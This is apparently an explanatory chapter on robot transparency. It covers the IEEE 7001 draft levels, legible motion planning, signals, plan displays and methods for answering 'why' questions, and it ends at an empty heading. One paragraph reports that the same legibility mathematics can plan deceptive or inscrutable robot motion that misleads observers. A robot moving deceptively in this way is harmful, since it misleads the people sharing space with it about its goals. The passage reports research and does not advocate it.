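The levels for users do not cover everything a good explanation might include. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* examines the draft's sample assessment of a medical diagnosis system, which required answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions. The assessment did not cover whether the system indicates how confident it is or can answer contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened and not another. For example, "Someone was in my way" does not answer "Why did you stop instead of going round him?" because it does not explain why the robot didn't go round.

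The visitor has no manual and may be in the flat for only ten minutes. He needs to recognise the robot as a machine and know what it is recording. Level 1 for the public follows the "Turing Red Flag" rule, which Toby Walsh proposed in 2016. Under this rule, people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself when an interaction begins. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since a robot's cameras may well capture people who never agreed to use it.

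Society also needs a basic understanding of robots, because people share public spaces with them and have a say in how governments regulate them. Winfield and colleagues call for panel debates, science cafés, documentaries and journalism that avoids hype. A robot maker cannot provide most of this, and an assessor could not find it by examining a robot. The paper's levels for this group therefore cover what the robot shows and what its maker publishes about it.

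A safety certifier needs evidence from the maker, and the paper distinguishes between two kinds. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. For the care robot, verification would show that it stops half a metre from a person, as specified. Validation would show that half a metre is enough for the people who will live with the robot, including those who use a walking frame.

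How much evidence a safety certifier needs depends on how dangerous the system is. A driverless car requires far stricter certification than a program that recommends music. The paper reserves source code, test materials and details of the training data for the higher levels of transparency, without specifying which levels require each.

An accident investigator arrives after the event and cannot repeat it, so she needs to know what was happening around the robot and, ideally, inside its controller. Winfield and colleagues take air accident investigation as their model because it has made flying safer and depends on flight recorders.

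Each level for investigators adds information to the level below. If someone falls over the care robot in the dark, a level 1 recording might show the person walking into it. A level 2 log would also show that the scanner measured 0.41 metres and that the controller commanded zero speed. At level 3, the log would also contain the decision to wait, and at level 4 the reason for it, such as "object closer than half a metre". The tools at level 5 might draw all of this on a floor plan.

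Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups have found, and they especially need to be able to interpret an investigator's conclusions. They may also want to know how the manufacturer runs its business, so the levels for this group are about the company. At level 1, the company might hold a certificate under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Level 2 requires it to have assessed the robot's ethical risks, for instance with BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. A court could use these records to judge whether the company had foreseen that someone might trip over the robot. The published standard seems to define this group a little more broadly, since the IEEE Standards Association describes the people in it as expert advisers in litigation or administrative actions.

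These groups can overlap. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* does not sort its criteria by stakeholder, on the grounds that there is no clear distinction between stakeholders. A nurse, for example, may use a hospital robot in the morning and walk past it as a bystander in the afternoon. The overlap does little harm to the standard, because she can benefit from the requirements for both groups. Merging the groups would cause a bigger problem, because a thorough data log could then make up for an incomprehensible manual in a single score.

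### Which levels build on one another

For most groups, the levels are cumulative, so a robot that meets one level also meets those below it. For example, a robot at level 4 for accident investigators must also meet levels 2 and 3, because the reasons for a decision are of little use without a record of the decision and what the sensors detected.

The levels for users are not cumulative. A designer may provide an interactive simulation instead of a manual, or provide both. A robot could also have a "why did you just do that?" function without a simulation. An assessor therefore has to list every level the robot meets for users. The paper's sample assessment of the teddy bear gives "1, 2" for users but only "2" for accident investigators.

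A robot that meets a higher level for users is not always more transparent. Suppose one care robot has a manual, a simulation and a function that answers "why" questions, and another has only a function that answers "what if" questions. The first meets levels 1, 2 and 3 and the second meets only level 4, but most users would probably learn more from the first.

### Why the upper levels went beyond existing practice

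When the working group wrote the levels, it had to decide whether most well-designed robots of the time should score highly. A scale based entirely on features that robots already had would have been easy for makers to adopt, but it would have given them little reason to change anything.

The group chose to push designers beyond existing practice. Level 1 generally requires something that a well-designed robot already has or that its maker can easily add, such as a manual. The requirements become more demanding from level 2 upwards, and some depended on techniques that researchers were still developing when the standard was written. The group was following the example of other projects in the same IEEE series, which also went beyond the scope of traditional standards because they dealt with ethical concerns.

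AI was also advancing quickly, and the group did not want the standard to go out of date, so it took account of advances it thought likely in the near term and, to some extent, the medium term, such as better explanations of machine learning. It ignored distant possibilities such as artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness because IEEE could update the standard if necessary.

Some levels on the scale are much harder to reach than others. According to Winfield and colleagues, a simulation for users was feasible in 2021, but robots that could answer "why" and "what if" questions were beyond the state of the art, though methods were emerging. A data log for investigators was not technically difficult to provide, although many robots lacked one. But level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard, and none existed for robots in general. Level 4 requires access to processes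 inside the controller that outside software cannot normally reach.

Level 4 for investigators is also much easier to meet for some robots than for others. If a robot has a reactive plan, its maker can log which rule fired and which condition triggered it. A learned policy has no list of reasons to log, so its maker would first have to work out which features of the input caused the movement. Certifiers face a similar difficulty, because methods for verifying systems that learn were still a research subject when the group wrote the draft.

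The standard sets its levels so high that some of the higher ones require techniques nobody could yet readily apply, which Winfield and colleagues accept as a limitation. They also admit that the field was too young for them to judge what was practical to require, either at the time or during the life of the standard. They argue that assessment is especially valuable for robots that learn, even if they score badly, because it shows what is missing.

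That reply is convincing as long as buyers can see the scores. A hospital choosing between two robots benefits from knowing that neither can explain its actions and that only one keeps a usable log. A scale that stopped at 2021 practice would not have shown that both robots lack explanations.

### What "compliant" means

Under the draft, a system complies if it meets at least level 1 for at least one group. A care robot with an adequate manual would therefore comply even if it had no recorder and its maker refused to show a certifier any test results.

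The low threshold is surprising given how strongly the people behind the standard feel about transparency. The standard's stated purpose includes the principle that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did, and a manual cannot ensure that. Winfield wrote in 2017 that operating an autonomous system without something like a flight recorder should be illegal, and the 2021 paper calls a recorder essential. But the draft requires a recorder only if a maker wants to claim a level for accident investigators.

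The rule exists because the standard covers so many kinds of system. In some harmless and limited uses, level 1 for a single group may be adequate. If the threshold were higher for all systems, a toy would have to meet the same requirement as a driverless car. The levels for different groups are independent, so a robot's level for certifiers can't be inferred from its level for users.

The draft therefore restricts how people should describe compliance. Winfield and colleagues warn that the bare statement "system x is compliant with P7001" would be misleading. The correct description is a System Transparency Assessment, which gives the levels for each of the five groups and the evidence for them. For the care robot, it might read "users 1 and 3, public 2, certifiers 2, accident investigators 2, lawyers and expert witnesses 1". A relative choosing a robot could see from this that it answers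 "why" questions but does not log the reasons for its decisions. From the word "compliant" alone, she could learn only that the robot had reached level 1 for at least one group, which might not include her.

The draft does not set a minimum profile for each type of robot. Winfield and colleagues say an ethical risk assessment should guide the choice of levels, and the right choice depends on the harm that could follow if the system failed or someone compromised it. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels. Their only general judgement is that a system that fails to reach level 1 for any group is unlikely to be transparent enough.

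## How a robot shows what it is about to do

Most levels of IEEE 7001 concern documents, answers and records, which people consult before or after a robot acts. But a visitor who meets a robot in a doorway has only a second or two to decide which way to step. None of the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe requires a robot to show its next move without being asked, though European Union law contains a similar requirement for some machines. A robot can show its next move through the way it moves, added signals such as lights and speech, or a live display of the plan its controller is running.

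### Predictable and legible motion

People watching someone reach across a table expect a particular movement if they know the person's goal, and work out the goal from the movement if they don't. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two separate properties of robot motion based on these inferences. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

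Moving predictably can conflict with showing the goal early. Psychologists have found that people expect others to pursue goals efficiently, so the most predictable path is usually the most efficient one, for instance the shortest. But if two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, the shortest paths to them start out almost the same. Someone watching a robot arm take one of these paths can tell little about which cup it will reach for until it is nearly there. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) compares a straight path in this situation with one that curves away early, which is less efficient but shows the goal sooner.

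To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of how an observer guesses. Suppose the arm started at *S* and has reached *Q* along a path ξ. The model gives each possible goal *G* this probability:

$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

Here *C* is the cost of the path so far, *V<sub>G</sub>(Q)* is the lowest cost of getting from *Q* to the goal, and *V<sub>G</sub>(S)* is the lowest cost of getting there from the start. *P(G)* is how likely the goal seemed before the arm moved, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares going to *G* through *Q* with going there directly. If passing through *Q* is an inefficient way to reach the left cup, the left cup becomes less likely to be the goal.

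As an illustration, take path length as the cost and put the arm at (0, 0), with one cup at (−1, 4) and the other at (1, 4). Both cups seem equally likely at first, and the arm is going for the right one. If it heads straight there, it passes through (0.5, 2) at the halfway point. From there the right cup is 2.06 units away and the left cup 2.50. Since the cups were equally far from the start and the cost so far is the same for both, only this difference of 0.44 matters:

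$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.44}} \approx 0.61$$

Suppose the arm goes to (1, 2) first and then straight up to the right cup. At (1, 2) the right cup is 2.00 units away and the left cup 2.83, which gives the right cup a probability of about 0.70. This path is less than 3% longer than the direct one.

The *legibility score* averages this probability over the whole movement:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^*\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

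*g\** is the true goal, *T* is the time the movement ends, and *f(t)* is a weight that gives early guesses more influence, because almost any movement makes the goal obvious by the end. The table below gives a rough version of the score for the two paths, using the observer's guesses at three points, weighted 3, 2 and 1.

| Distance up the table | Weight | Right cup, direct path | Right cup, detour |
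|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Weighted average | | 0.59 | 0.65 |

These probabilities depend on how heavily path length is weighted. If each unit of length counted as ten, the right cup would already have a probability of 0.99 halfway along the direct path. A designer has to adjust the weighting to match how people judge. The detour does better than the direct path with either weighting.

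Researchers still use these definitions. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures legibility with a similar average that gives more weight to the early part of the movement. It measures predictability by how probable each step of the finished path would have seemed to someone who knew the goal. An exaggerated movement can raise the legibility score and lower the predictability score.

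### Filling tea orders with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested whether legible motion helps people work with a robot. Eighteen people, five of whom had a technical background, filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins.

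Each participant did this with legible, predictable and "functional" motion, in varying order. The functional motion came from a standard planner that looks only for a collision-free path. It tries random arm positions until a chain of them reaches the goal, and the resulting motion can be erratic. The researchers made all movements last equally long so that no kind of motion was faster.

Each round had four orders, and the third was the main test because the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot. On that order, participants identified the cup in 33% less time when the robot's motion was legible than when it was predictable, and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, both kinds of motion worked equally well.

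The benefit to the whole task was less clear. Fifteen participants finished the third order sooner with legible motion, but the average difference in total time was not statistically significant. In videos, some people identified the cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check their guess. They might stop checking after a week with the robot, but the experiment was too short to test this.

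Twelve of the 18 participants in the tea experiment preferred the legible motion overall. Their ratings of the collaboration also tended to favour it over predictable motion, but not significantly, and they felt equally safe with both. The gain in speed on ambiguous reaches is better supported. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion did improve people's trust, comfort and sense of safety.

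Functional motion did much worse than either alternative, though the study's design made it look worse than it usually is. The researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible, to see what happens when such a planner accidentally misleads people. Participants read intentions into the erratic movement. One thought the robot was "searching before selecting a cup", and another said it "tricked me". The planner had no representation of the participant, so it could not have been trying to trick anyone.

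People also misjudged their own expectations. They tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable than the predictable one, and some called the efficient path inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that participants mistook whatever made their task easier for what they had expected. In an online follow-up, 16 people imagined the movement before watching videos, and did not have to guess a goal. About 70% of their choices went to the predictable motion. Assessments that ask users afterwards whether a robot moved as they expected could run into the same problem.

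### More cups, longer detours and other viewpoints

The observer model needs a list of possible goals, and a path that works for one list may fail for another. Suppose someone adds a third cup to the illustrative table, at (3, 4), and the observer considers all three equally likely at the start. Halfway along the direct path, the right cup is still the best guess, with a probability of 0.41. But at (1, 2), on the detour that worked well with two cups, the new cup is now the best guess, with a probability of 0.42 against 0.40 for the right cup. In a cluttered kitchen a robot may have dozens of plausible targets, and a detour away from one will often take the arm towards another.

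A planner that maximises the score can also exaggerate the movement too much. The cost of the path so far appears in the formula for every goal and cancels out, so the score includes no penalty for a bizarre detour. With two cups, swinging out to (3, 2) would raise the probability of the right cup to 0.84, but make the whole path more than 50% longer than the direct one. A real observer might conclude that the arm was reaching for something else or had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the planner could stray from the expected path. In their tests with novices, legibility improved within the limit. Beyond it, people were confused and less confident that they knew what the robot was going to do.

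Legibility also depends on where the observer stands. Someone across the table can easily see the detour move the hand sideways. From the right-hand end of the table, the same shift only brings the hand a little nearer, and someone behind the robot may not see the hand at all. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes an earlier method that calculates legibility from the observer's viewpoint and accounts for objects that block the view. It also notes that engineers hand-built the observer models used in earlier work, and it proposes training such models instead.

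*Legibot* (2024) deals with a service robot that delivers something to one person in a group. Its planner takes into account where each observer is and which way they are facing. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes how to plan a single movement for several observers at once. A designer may then have to decide whose understanding matters most. In the flat, the robot might swing wide to show the visitor that it will pass on his left, but the woman in bed might think it was turning back to the kitchen.

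The same mathematics can hide a robot's goal. A planner that can maximise the probability an observer assigns to the right cup can just as easily do so for the wrong one, and Dragan (2015) extended the method to deception in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* also covers motion that is deliberately hard to read. Someone who has learned to rely on a robot's early movements would be easier to mislead than someone who waits for it to finish.

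Learned policies need a different technique, because the classic method requires a planner that is given the goal and can score alternative paths. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* aims to control how strongly a movement expresses its goal, using networks that generate the movement by gradually refining random noise. This could help with robots that learn to reach by imitating people, though the designer still has to know which goal the robot should express.

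Whole errands can be more or less legible too. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies legibility to plans, where the robot's choice of actions reveals its goal. Suppose a care robot needs to fetch both water and tablets. It might fetch water for several reasons, such as filling a vase, but it fetches tablets only when someone is due to take them. If it collects the tablets first, anyone in the kitchen can tell early on what it is doing. This order takes the robot little extra effort, and people who see the robot only briefly can still understand the clue. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility* cites work that considers such implicit communication especially relevant when the robot and observer cannot communicate explicitly.

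### Lights, sounds, speech and projected paths

A visitor may need to know whether a robot is about to start moving, but a robot that is standing still gives no clue through motion. Designers can add a signal such as a flashing light, but the light could also be meant to attract attention or ask for help.

People can see a light at a glance, and it doesn't disturb anyone who is asleep, but its meaning is a convention they have to learn. Drivers understand a car's indicator because they have all learned the same code, while a pulsing blue strip on a robot may mean "ready", "charging" or "about to turn", depending on the maker. A sound also reaches people who are facing the other way. However, a beep warns them only that a machine is near, not which way it will go, and in a warehouse full of beeping machines workers may stop noticing the sound.

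Listeners don't have to learn a code to understand speech, but speech takes time. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers about a metre in the two seconds it takes to say "I am going to turn left." The visitor facing it may also wonder whose left it means. A projector avoids that problem by drawing the robot's path on the floor, so he can see which part of the doorway to leave free. But strong sunlight can wash out the projection, and the woman in bed can't see the floor in the hall. Speech suits her better, so a robot for that flat might need both speech and a projector.

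Any of these signals can fail to match what the robot does. For example, an arrow on the floor may show that the planner has chosen to go left, but if a separate safety program then stops the wheels, the arrow is wrong. To be honest in the sense of the IEEE definition, a signal has to follow the command that actually reaches the motors, or at least change as soon as another program overrides the plan.

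Also, a robot can signal only what its controller has already computed. If a planner has computed the route to the bedroom, a projector can show all of it. A vision-language-action model that outputs only the next few movements doesn't produce a route to project. With a hierarchical model, a loudspeaker could announce the current subtask, such as "pick up the glass", but the announcement's reliability depends on how reliably the network that moves the arm follows that subtask.

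### Watching the plan while it runs

Researchers have also displayed the controller's plan instead of designing a signal for each action. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tried this with R5, a small wheeled robot that roams a room looking for people. Its controller is a reactive plan in which each behaviour has a human-readable name. A program called ABOD3 draws the plan as a diagram and highlights the parts as they run.

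In an online experiment, 45 people watched a video of R5, some with the diagram beside it and some without. They then described what the robot was doing, and the researchers scored each description's accuracy from 0 to 6. The average was about 1.9 without the diagram and 3.4 with it. In a second experiment, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, and the averages were about 1.9 and 3.5.

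Without the diagram, people came up with elaborate theories. One online viewer suggested that R5 was mapping the room and might be about to throw something into a bucket.

Even those who saw the diagram scored little more than half marks on average, so it left a good deal unexplained. Online, about two thirds of those who saw it said that the robot was "thinking", compared with about one third of those who did not, although the two groups rated the robot's intelligence about the same. Those who said it was thinking may have meant only that it was selecting among behaviours, which R5 does. If they meant something closer to human thought, the diagram helped them understand what the robot did but gave them a worse idea of what kind of thing it was.

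A diagram is of no use to someone who can't see a screen or is looking at the robot. Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, gave R5 a synthetic voice that describes the plan as it runs. In a study with 68 people, those who heard the muttering understood the robot better than those who watched it without the voice. A voice has to leave out most of the plan, because the controller goes through it many times during one sentence, so the designer has to choose which changes to announce. A few hours of commentary could also become tiresome in a flat where someone is trying to rest.

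R5 is an easy case because its plan is short and made of named behaviours. A learned policy has no named behaviours to highlight. The programmer chooses the names of R5's behaviours. If she labels the stopping rule "be polite", the display will show "be polite" whenever something comes too close, and people will read more into the rule than it contains. Both experiments measured people's general understanding of the robot, so they do not establish how well someone with the diagram could predict its next turn. An arrow on the floor would probably be more useful than the diagram to the visitor in the doorway.

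### The humanoid that drops to its knees

People also see signals where the designers intended none. In Agility Robotics' promotional video for Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid unveiled in September 2026, the robot lowers itself when a person comes round a corner. Tangermann (2026) wrote in the Futurism article *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that it "cowers in apparent fear and drops to its knees".

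Agility describes the same movement without mentioning fear. Its press release, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026), presents the robot as able to work safely among people. According to the company's announcement, as quoted by Tangermann, Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

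TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that when someone is at a distance, Digit 5 moves aside or waits for them to pass. If someone comes very close, it may fold its legs and sit to reduce the risk of a collision. Agility wanted to move away from robots that switch off when a person approaches and then need a restart. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* adds that a separate safety controller triggers these responses.

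The robot probably sits because of the risk of falling. A standing humanoid that loses power can fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. An earlier version of Digit has an emergency stop that keeps power flowing to the joints until the robot can come to rest without toppling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A robot that is already sitting has a much shorter distance to fall. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* describes the movement in its headline as a safety system, not fear, and lists switching off the motors among the robot's responses.

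Describing the robot's behaviour as "fear" helps people predict that it will react when they come close, much as "coward" helps an observer predict what Braitenberg's Vehicle 2a will do. But the description can mislead people who infer more from it. A worker might try to calm the robot by speaking softly, which will have no effect if the safety controller responds only to where people are. He might also expect the robot to stay down until it felt safe with him, but it may get up as soon as its sensors no longer detect anyone nearby.

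techAU and Türkiye Gazetesi report that Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to signal its next move. These signals could correct some of the misreadings, but neither report gives results on whether workers understand them. Customers will not get early access to the robot until the first half of 2027.

The most dangerous misreading would occur when the robot stays standing because its sensors have failed to detect an approaching worker. If he has seen it kneel as if afraid of strangers, he may conclude that it has got used to him, when it could in fact swing a 20-kilogram load into him.

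## How a robot works out an answer to “Why did you do that?”

Signals and legible motion help people who are about to share a doorway with a robot, but after it does something puzzling, they may want to ask it why. At level 3 for users, the draft of IEEE 7001 requires an answer but lets the maker choose how the robot produces it. The choice matters because two programs can give different explanations for the same stop in the same doorway.

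### What people want to know when they ask why

When the woman in bed asks "Why did you stop?", she may mean "instead of driving on" or "instead of going round him", and the two questions need different answers. In contrastive questions like these, researchers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) cites Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences for the finding that human explanations are causal, contrastive and contextual. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites several studies in which people's questions about plans took the form "Why did you do this instead of that?"

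People often leave the foil out. Only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected contained one. They suggest that a robot could infer a missing foil from the alternatives it had. If someone asks why it chose the orange, for example, it can check what other fruit was on the table. When the robot stopped in the doorway, the most likely foil was driving on, because it had been driving a moment earlier. But if the woman can see the visitor, she is asking about something else, and "someone is in the way" doesn't answer her question, even though it is true.

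The foil also helps the robot decide what to leave out. The hall light was on, the battery was at 74% and the robot was carrying tablets, but it would still have stopped if any of these had been different. A good answer names a fact that, if different, would have led to the foil.

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) reports that Daniel Dennett divided why-questions further into "how come?" and "what for?". "Someone was 41 centimetres away" answers "how come?", and "to avoid hitting him" answers "what for?". The survey describes "what for?" as particularly important. People explain each other's deliberate actions through goals and beliefs, and de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that robots should explain theirs the same way.

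However, a goal alone may be of little use. Wang and colleagues gave 33 people from academic institutions written descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected during a household task. The participants rated possible explanations from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). Explanations giving only the high-level goal averaged 1.59, while those giving the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. The descriptions had already stated the task, so the goal gave participants little new information. The visitor in the doorway doesn't know about the tablets and might find the goal more useful. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, Kopecka, Such and Luck compared explanations based on beliefs, on goals and on both, and found the combination the most useful.

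### A log of the stop

Suppose the care robot kept this log on the evening it stopped:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 21:00:02 | Goal adopted: take tablets to bedroom (nine o'clock schedule) |
| 21:00:40 | Step started: drive through bedroom doorway |
| 21:00:44 | Scanner reading 0.41 m; belief added: person in doorway |
| 21:00:44 | "Drive through" failed: object closer than 0.50 m; speed set to zero |
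| 21:00:45 | "Go round" failed: free gap 0.35 m, robot needs 0.60 m |
| 21:00:45 | "Wait until clear" started; battery 74% |

A real robot would record only the entries its own type of controller produces. This log combines entries from several types of controller so that the same stop can illustrate every method.

### Tracing goals and beliefs

A belief-desire-intention agent stores its goals and beliefs as data, so to explain an action it needs only a record of how they changed. In 2019, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues described a "Why did you do that?" button for such robots. The general technique is to record every belief the agent gains or loses, every goal it adopts and every plan it selects. When the user asks about an action, the program finds the plan that contained it, then the goal the plan served and the beliefs that made the plan applicable.

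A full trace can contain dozens of beliefs, and Wang and colleagues propose a way to select from them. Each plan in their system has a context condition, a set of beliefs that must hold before the robot can use the plan. To explain an action, the program collects the conditions of the current plan and the plans above it. It then reads forward through the current plan to the first step that will change one of those conditions.

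In one example, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it drives to the dishwasher first, without the cups. The relevant condition is the closed dishwasher door, and the step that changes it is opening the door. The robot can therefore explain that the door is closed and that it is going to open it.

When the robot stops at the doorway, the conditions are the nine o'clock schedule, the visitor in front of the robot and the narrow gap. No step in the waiting plan will move the visitor, so the algorithm returns all the remaining steps. A short answer would be "I stopped because someone is standing in the doorway." A detailed one would be "I am bringing your nine o'clock tablets. Someone is standing in the doorway and there is no room to go round him, so I will wait until he moves and then drive through."

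This method starts from the robot's beliefs, which may be false. If the scanner picked up a coat on a hook and the robot took it for a person, the robot will answer that someone is standing in the doorway. The answer describes the robot's reasoning correctly but is wrong about the flat. To find the mistake, the woman would need the camera image or scanner reading that produced the belief, which the trace may not include.

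*WHY* (2017) describes a similar method for a robot navigator whose controller consists of components called Advisors. One Advisor favours getting close to the target, for instance, and another forbids moves that end too near an obstacle. The program finds the Advisors responsible for a decision and puts their reasons into sentence templates. In the doorway, it might produce "I waited because something is too close." The detailed version could add that another Advisor favoured continuing towards the bedroom. The method wouldn't work on a single neural network because it needs a controller whose parts each have a reason a person can understand.

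### Searching a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree shows which larger task each action belongs to. But trees can be very deep, and reading out every level would make a poor explanation. *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) therefore labels parts of the tree as a goal, subgoals, steps and actions.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) summarises how the method of Han and colleagues answers three questions. For "What are you doing?", the program describes the node that is running. For "Why are you doing this?", it describes a node higher in the tree. For "What is your goal?", it describes the whole tree, or the part that serves a subgoal.

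In the doorway, the running node is "wait until clear". It sits under "get through the doorway", which sits under "take tablets to bedroom". The short answer is "I am waiting so that I can get through the doorway", and the detailed one adds "so that I can bring your tablets". Neither answer mentions the visitor, because the method explains what the waiting is for but not what caused it. Love and colleagues point out that it also can't answer questions about things the robot did not do.

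Their own method can, because it tests what would have happened in different circumstances. The robot stores snapshots of the tree and its data as it runs. A program builds a causal model from the tree's structure and a list of the data each node reads and changes. The user's question becomes a formal query with a fact and a foil, such as *why(wait, go round)*. The program then changes one value at a time in the model, recalculates the decision and keeps the changes that produce the foil.

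| Value changed | What the robot would have done | Explains why it didn't drive on? | Explains why it didn't go round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest object: 0.41 m to 0.50 m | Driven on | Yes | No |
| Free gap: 0.35 m to 0.60 m | Gone round | No | Yes |
| Battery: 74% to 50% | Waited | No | No |

If the woman asks why the robot didn't go round, the short answer is "The gap beside him was too narrow." The detailed answer adds the counterfactual: "The gap was 35 centimetres. If it had been 60, I would have gone round him."

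Sometimes no single change is enough. If both the visitor and a chair are within half a metre, moving either one still leaves the other in the way. The program then tries pairs of changes, and after that larger combinations, up to a limit. With *N* variables that can each take *R* other values, there are this many combinations of *D* changes:

$$\binom{N}{D}R^{D}$$

With 20 variables that can each take five other values, there are 100 possible single changes, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples. The search usually tests far fewer, because it stops at the smallest number of changes that yields an answer. Love and colleagues report that their method ran in real time on simulated trees.

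The method depends on the list of what each node reads. If the programmer forgot to record that "go round" depends on the free gap, the search won't vary the gap and will miss the explanation. The method may also produce too many explanations. In the paper, one query about a tree with only five nodes produced eight, and something has to choose among them. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* notes that counterfactuals for robots should be feasible. A designer could use feasibility as a filter, keeping an explanation in which the visitor shifts to one side and dropping one in which the robot is narrower.

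### Comparing plans and correcting the user's picture

A planner chooses to wait because its search found no better plan, so there may be no particular rule that explains the choice. A program can explain it by working out how the foil, the alternative the questioner had in mind, would have compared. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* describes how Krarup and colleagues turn a contrastive question ("Why this rather than that?") into a constraint.

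Suppose the woman asks, "Why did you wait instead of coming through the living room?" The program has the planner find the best plan that uses the living room, then compares that plan with the original. If the detour would take 70 seconds and the expected wait was 15, the short answer is "Waiting should be quicker." The detailed answer gives both times. These times depend on the planner's model, and the 15 seconds is only a guess about how long the visitor will stand there.

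The woman may be puzzled because her own picture of the robot is wrong. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed treating explanation as *model reconciliation*. The robot has a model of the task, *M<sub>R</sub>*, and an estimate of the user's model, *M<sub>H</sub>*. Its plan π\* is the best one in its own model but not in hers. The program looks for the smallest set of corrections ε, taken from the differences between the two models, that makes the robot's plan the best one in hers as well:

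$$\min_{\varepsilon}\ |\varepsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, M_H+\varepsilon)=\min_{\pi} C(\pi, M_H+\varepsilon)$$

*C* is the cost of a plan in a given model. Suppose driving straight through takes 5 seconds, going round someone takes 8, and waiting takes 20. The woman can't see the visitor and thinks the robot is narrow enough to pass almost anything. The program tries the possible corrections:

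| Correction to her model | Best plan in her model |
|---|---|
| None | Drive straight through |
| A visitor is in the doorway | Go round him |
| The robot needs 60 cm | Drive straight through |
| Both | Wait |

Waiting is the best plan only when both corrections are made. The short answer is therefore "Someone is in the doorway and I am too wide to go round him." The detailed answer adds that the robot is 60 centimetres wide and the gap is 35. The visitor already knows that he is in the doorway, so he only needs to hear "I am too wide to go round you."

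But the robot can't inspect her model and has to guess it. If it wrongly assumes she can see the visitor from her bed, it will leave out the fact she most needs. The number of possible sets of corrections also doubles with every difference between the models, so 20 differences give more than a million. The search ends once the robot's plan makes sense to her, so she may still have other false beliefs about the robot, such as that it would call for help if she fell.

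A simpler approach is to track roughly how much each user knows. Han and colleagues describe a system by Milliez and colleagues for a robot that makes a pie with a human partner. The robot explains every step to someone new, asks a beginner whether to explain, only names the current step for an intermediate user, and gives an expert no explanation.

### Summarising the conditions under which it stops

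All these methods need a controller, or at least a model of one, whose parts a program can examine. In 2017, Hayes and Shah proposed a method that can also work for a learned policy, because it looks for patterns in when the robot takes each action. Han and colleagues describe a similar system in which programmers mark the functions that carry out actions and the variables most likely to matter. The robot then records those variables before and after each action.

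To summarise when the robot stops, a program converts the recorded values into yes-or-no statements, such as "something is within half a metre" or "the robot is carrying tablets". It then searches for the shortest combination of statements that was true whenever the robot stopped and false whenever it didn't, and puts this into a sentence that begins "I stop when...".

Suppose the records cover 200 moments, and the robot stopped in 12 of them. Something was within half a metre every time it stopped and never when it kept going. It was carrying tablets at only seven of the 12 stops, so carrying tablets is not a condition for stopping. The short answer is "I stop when something is close." The detailed answer is "I stop when something is within half a metre, whether or not I am carrying tablets."

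*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* calls questions about how a robot decides in general *global* and questions about one decision at a particular time *local*. A summary answers a global question. If the woman wants to know about tonight, the program must also check that the condition was true at 21:00:44. Otherwise, the robot may give her its general rule when it actually stopped because of a fault.

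The records can also suggest the wrong condition. If visitors always switch on the hall light and nobody else does, "I stop when the hall light is on" fits all 200 moments just as well. To rule it out, someone has to switch on the light with nobody near the robot, or stand in its way in the dark. If the robot uses a learned policy that takes in camera images, the real cause may be something in the image that no programmer wrote a yes-or-no statement for.

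### Giving the log to a language model

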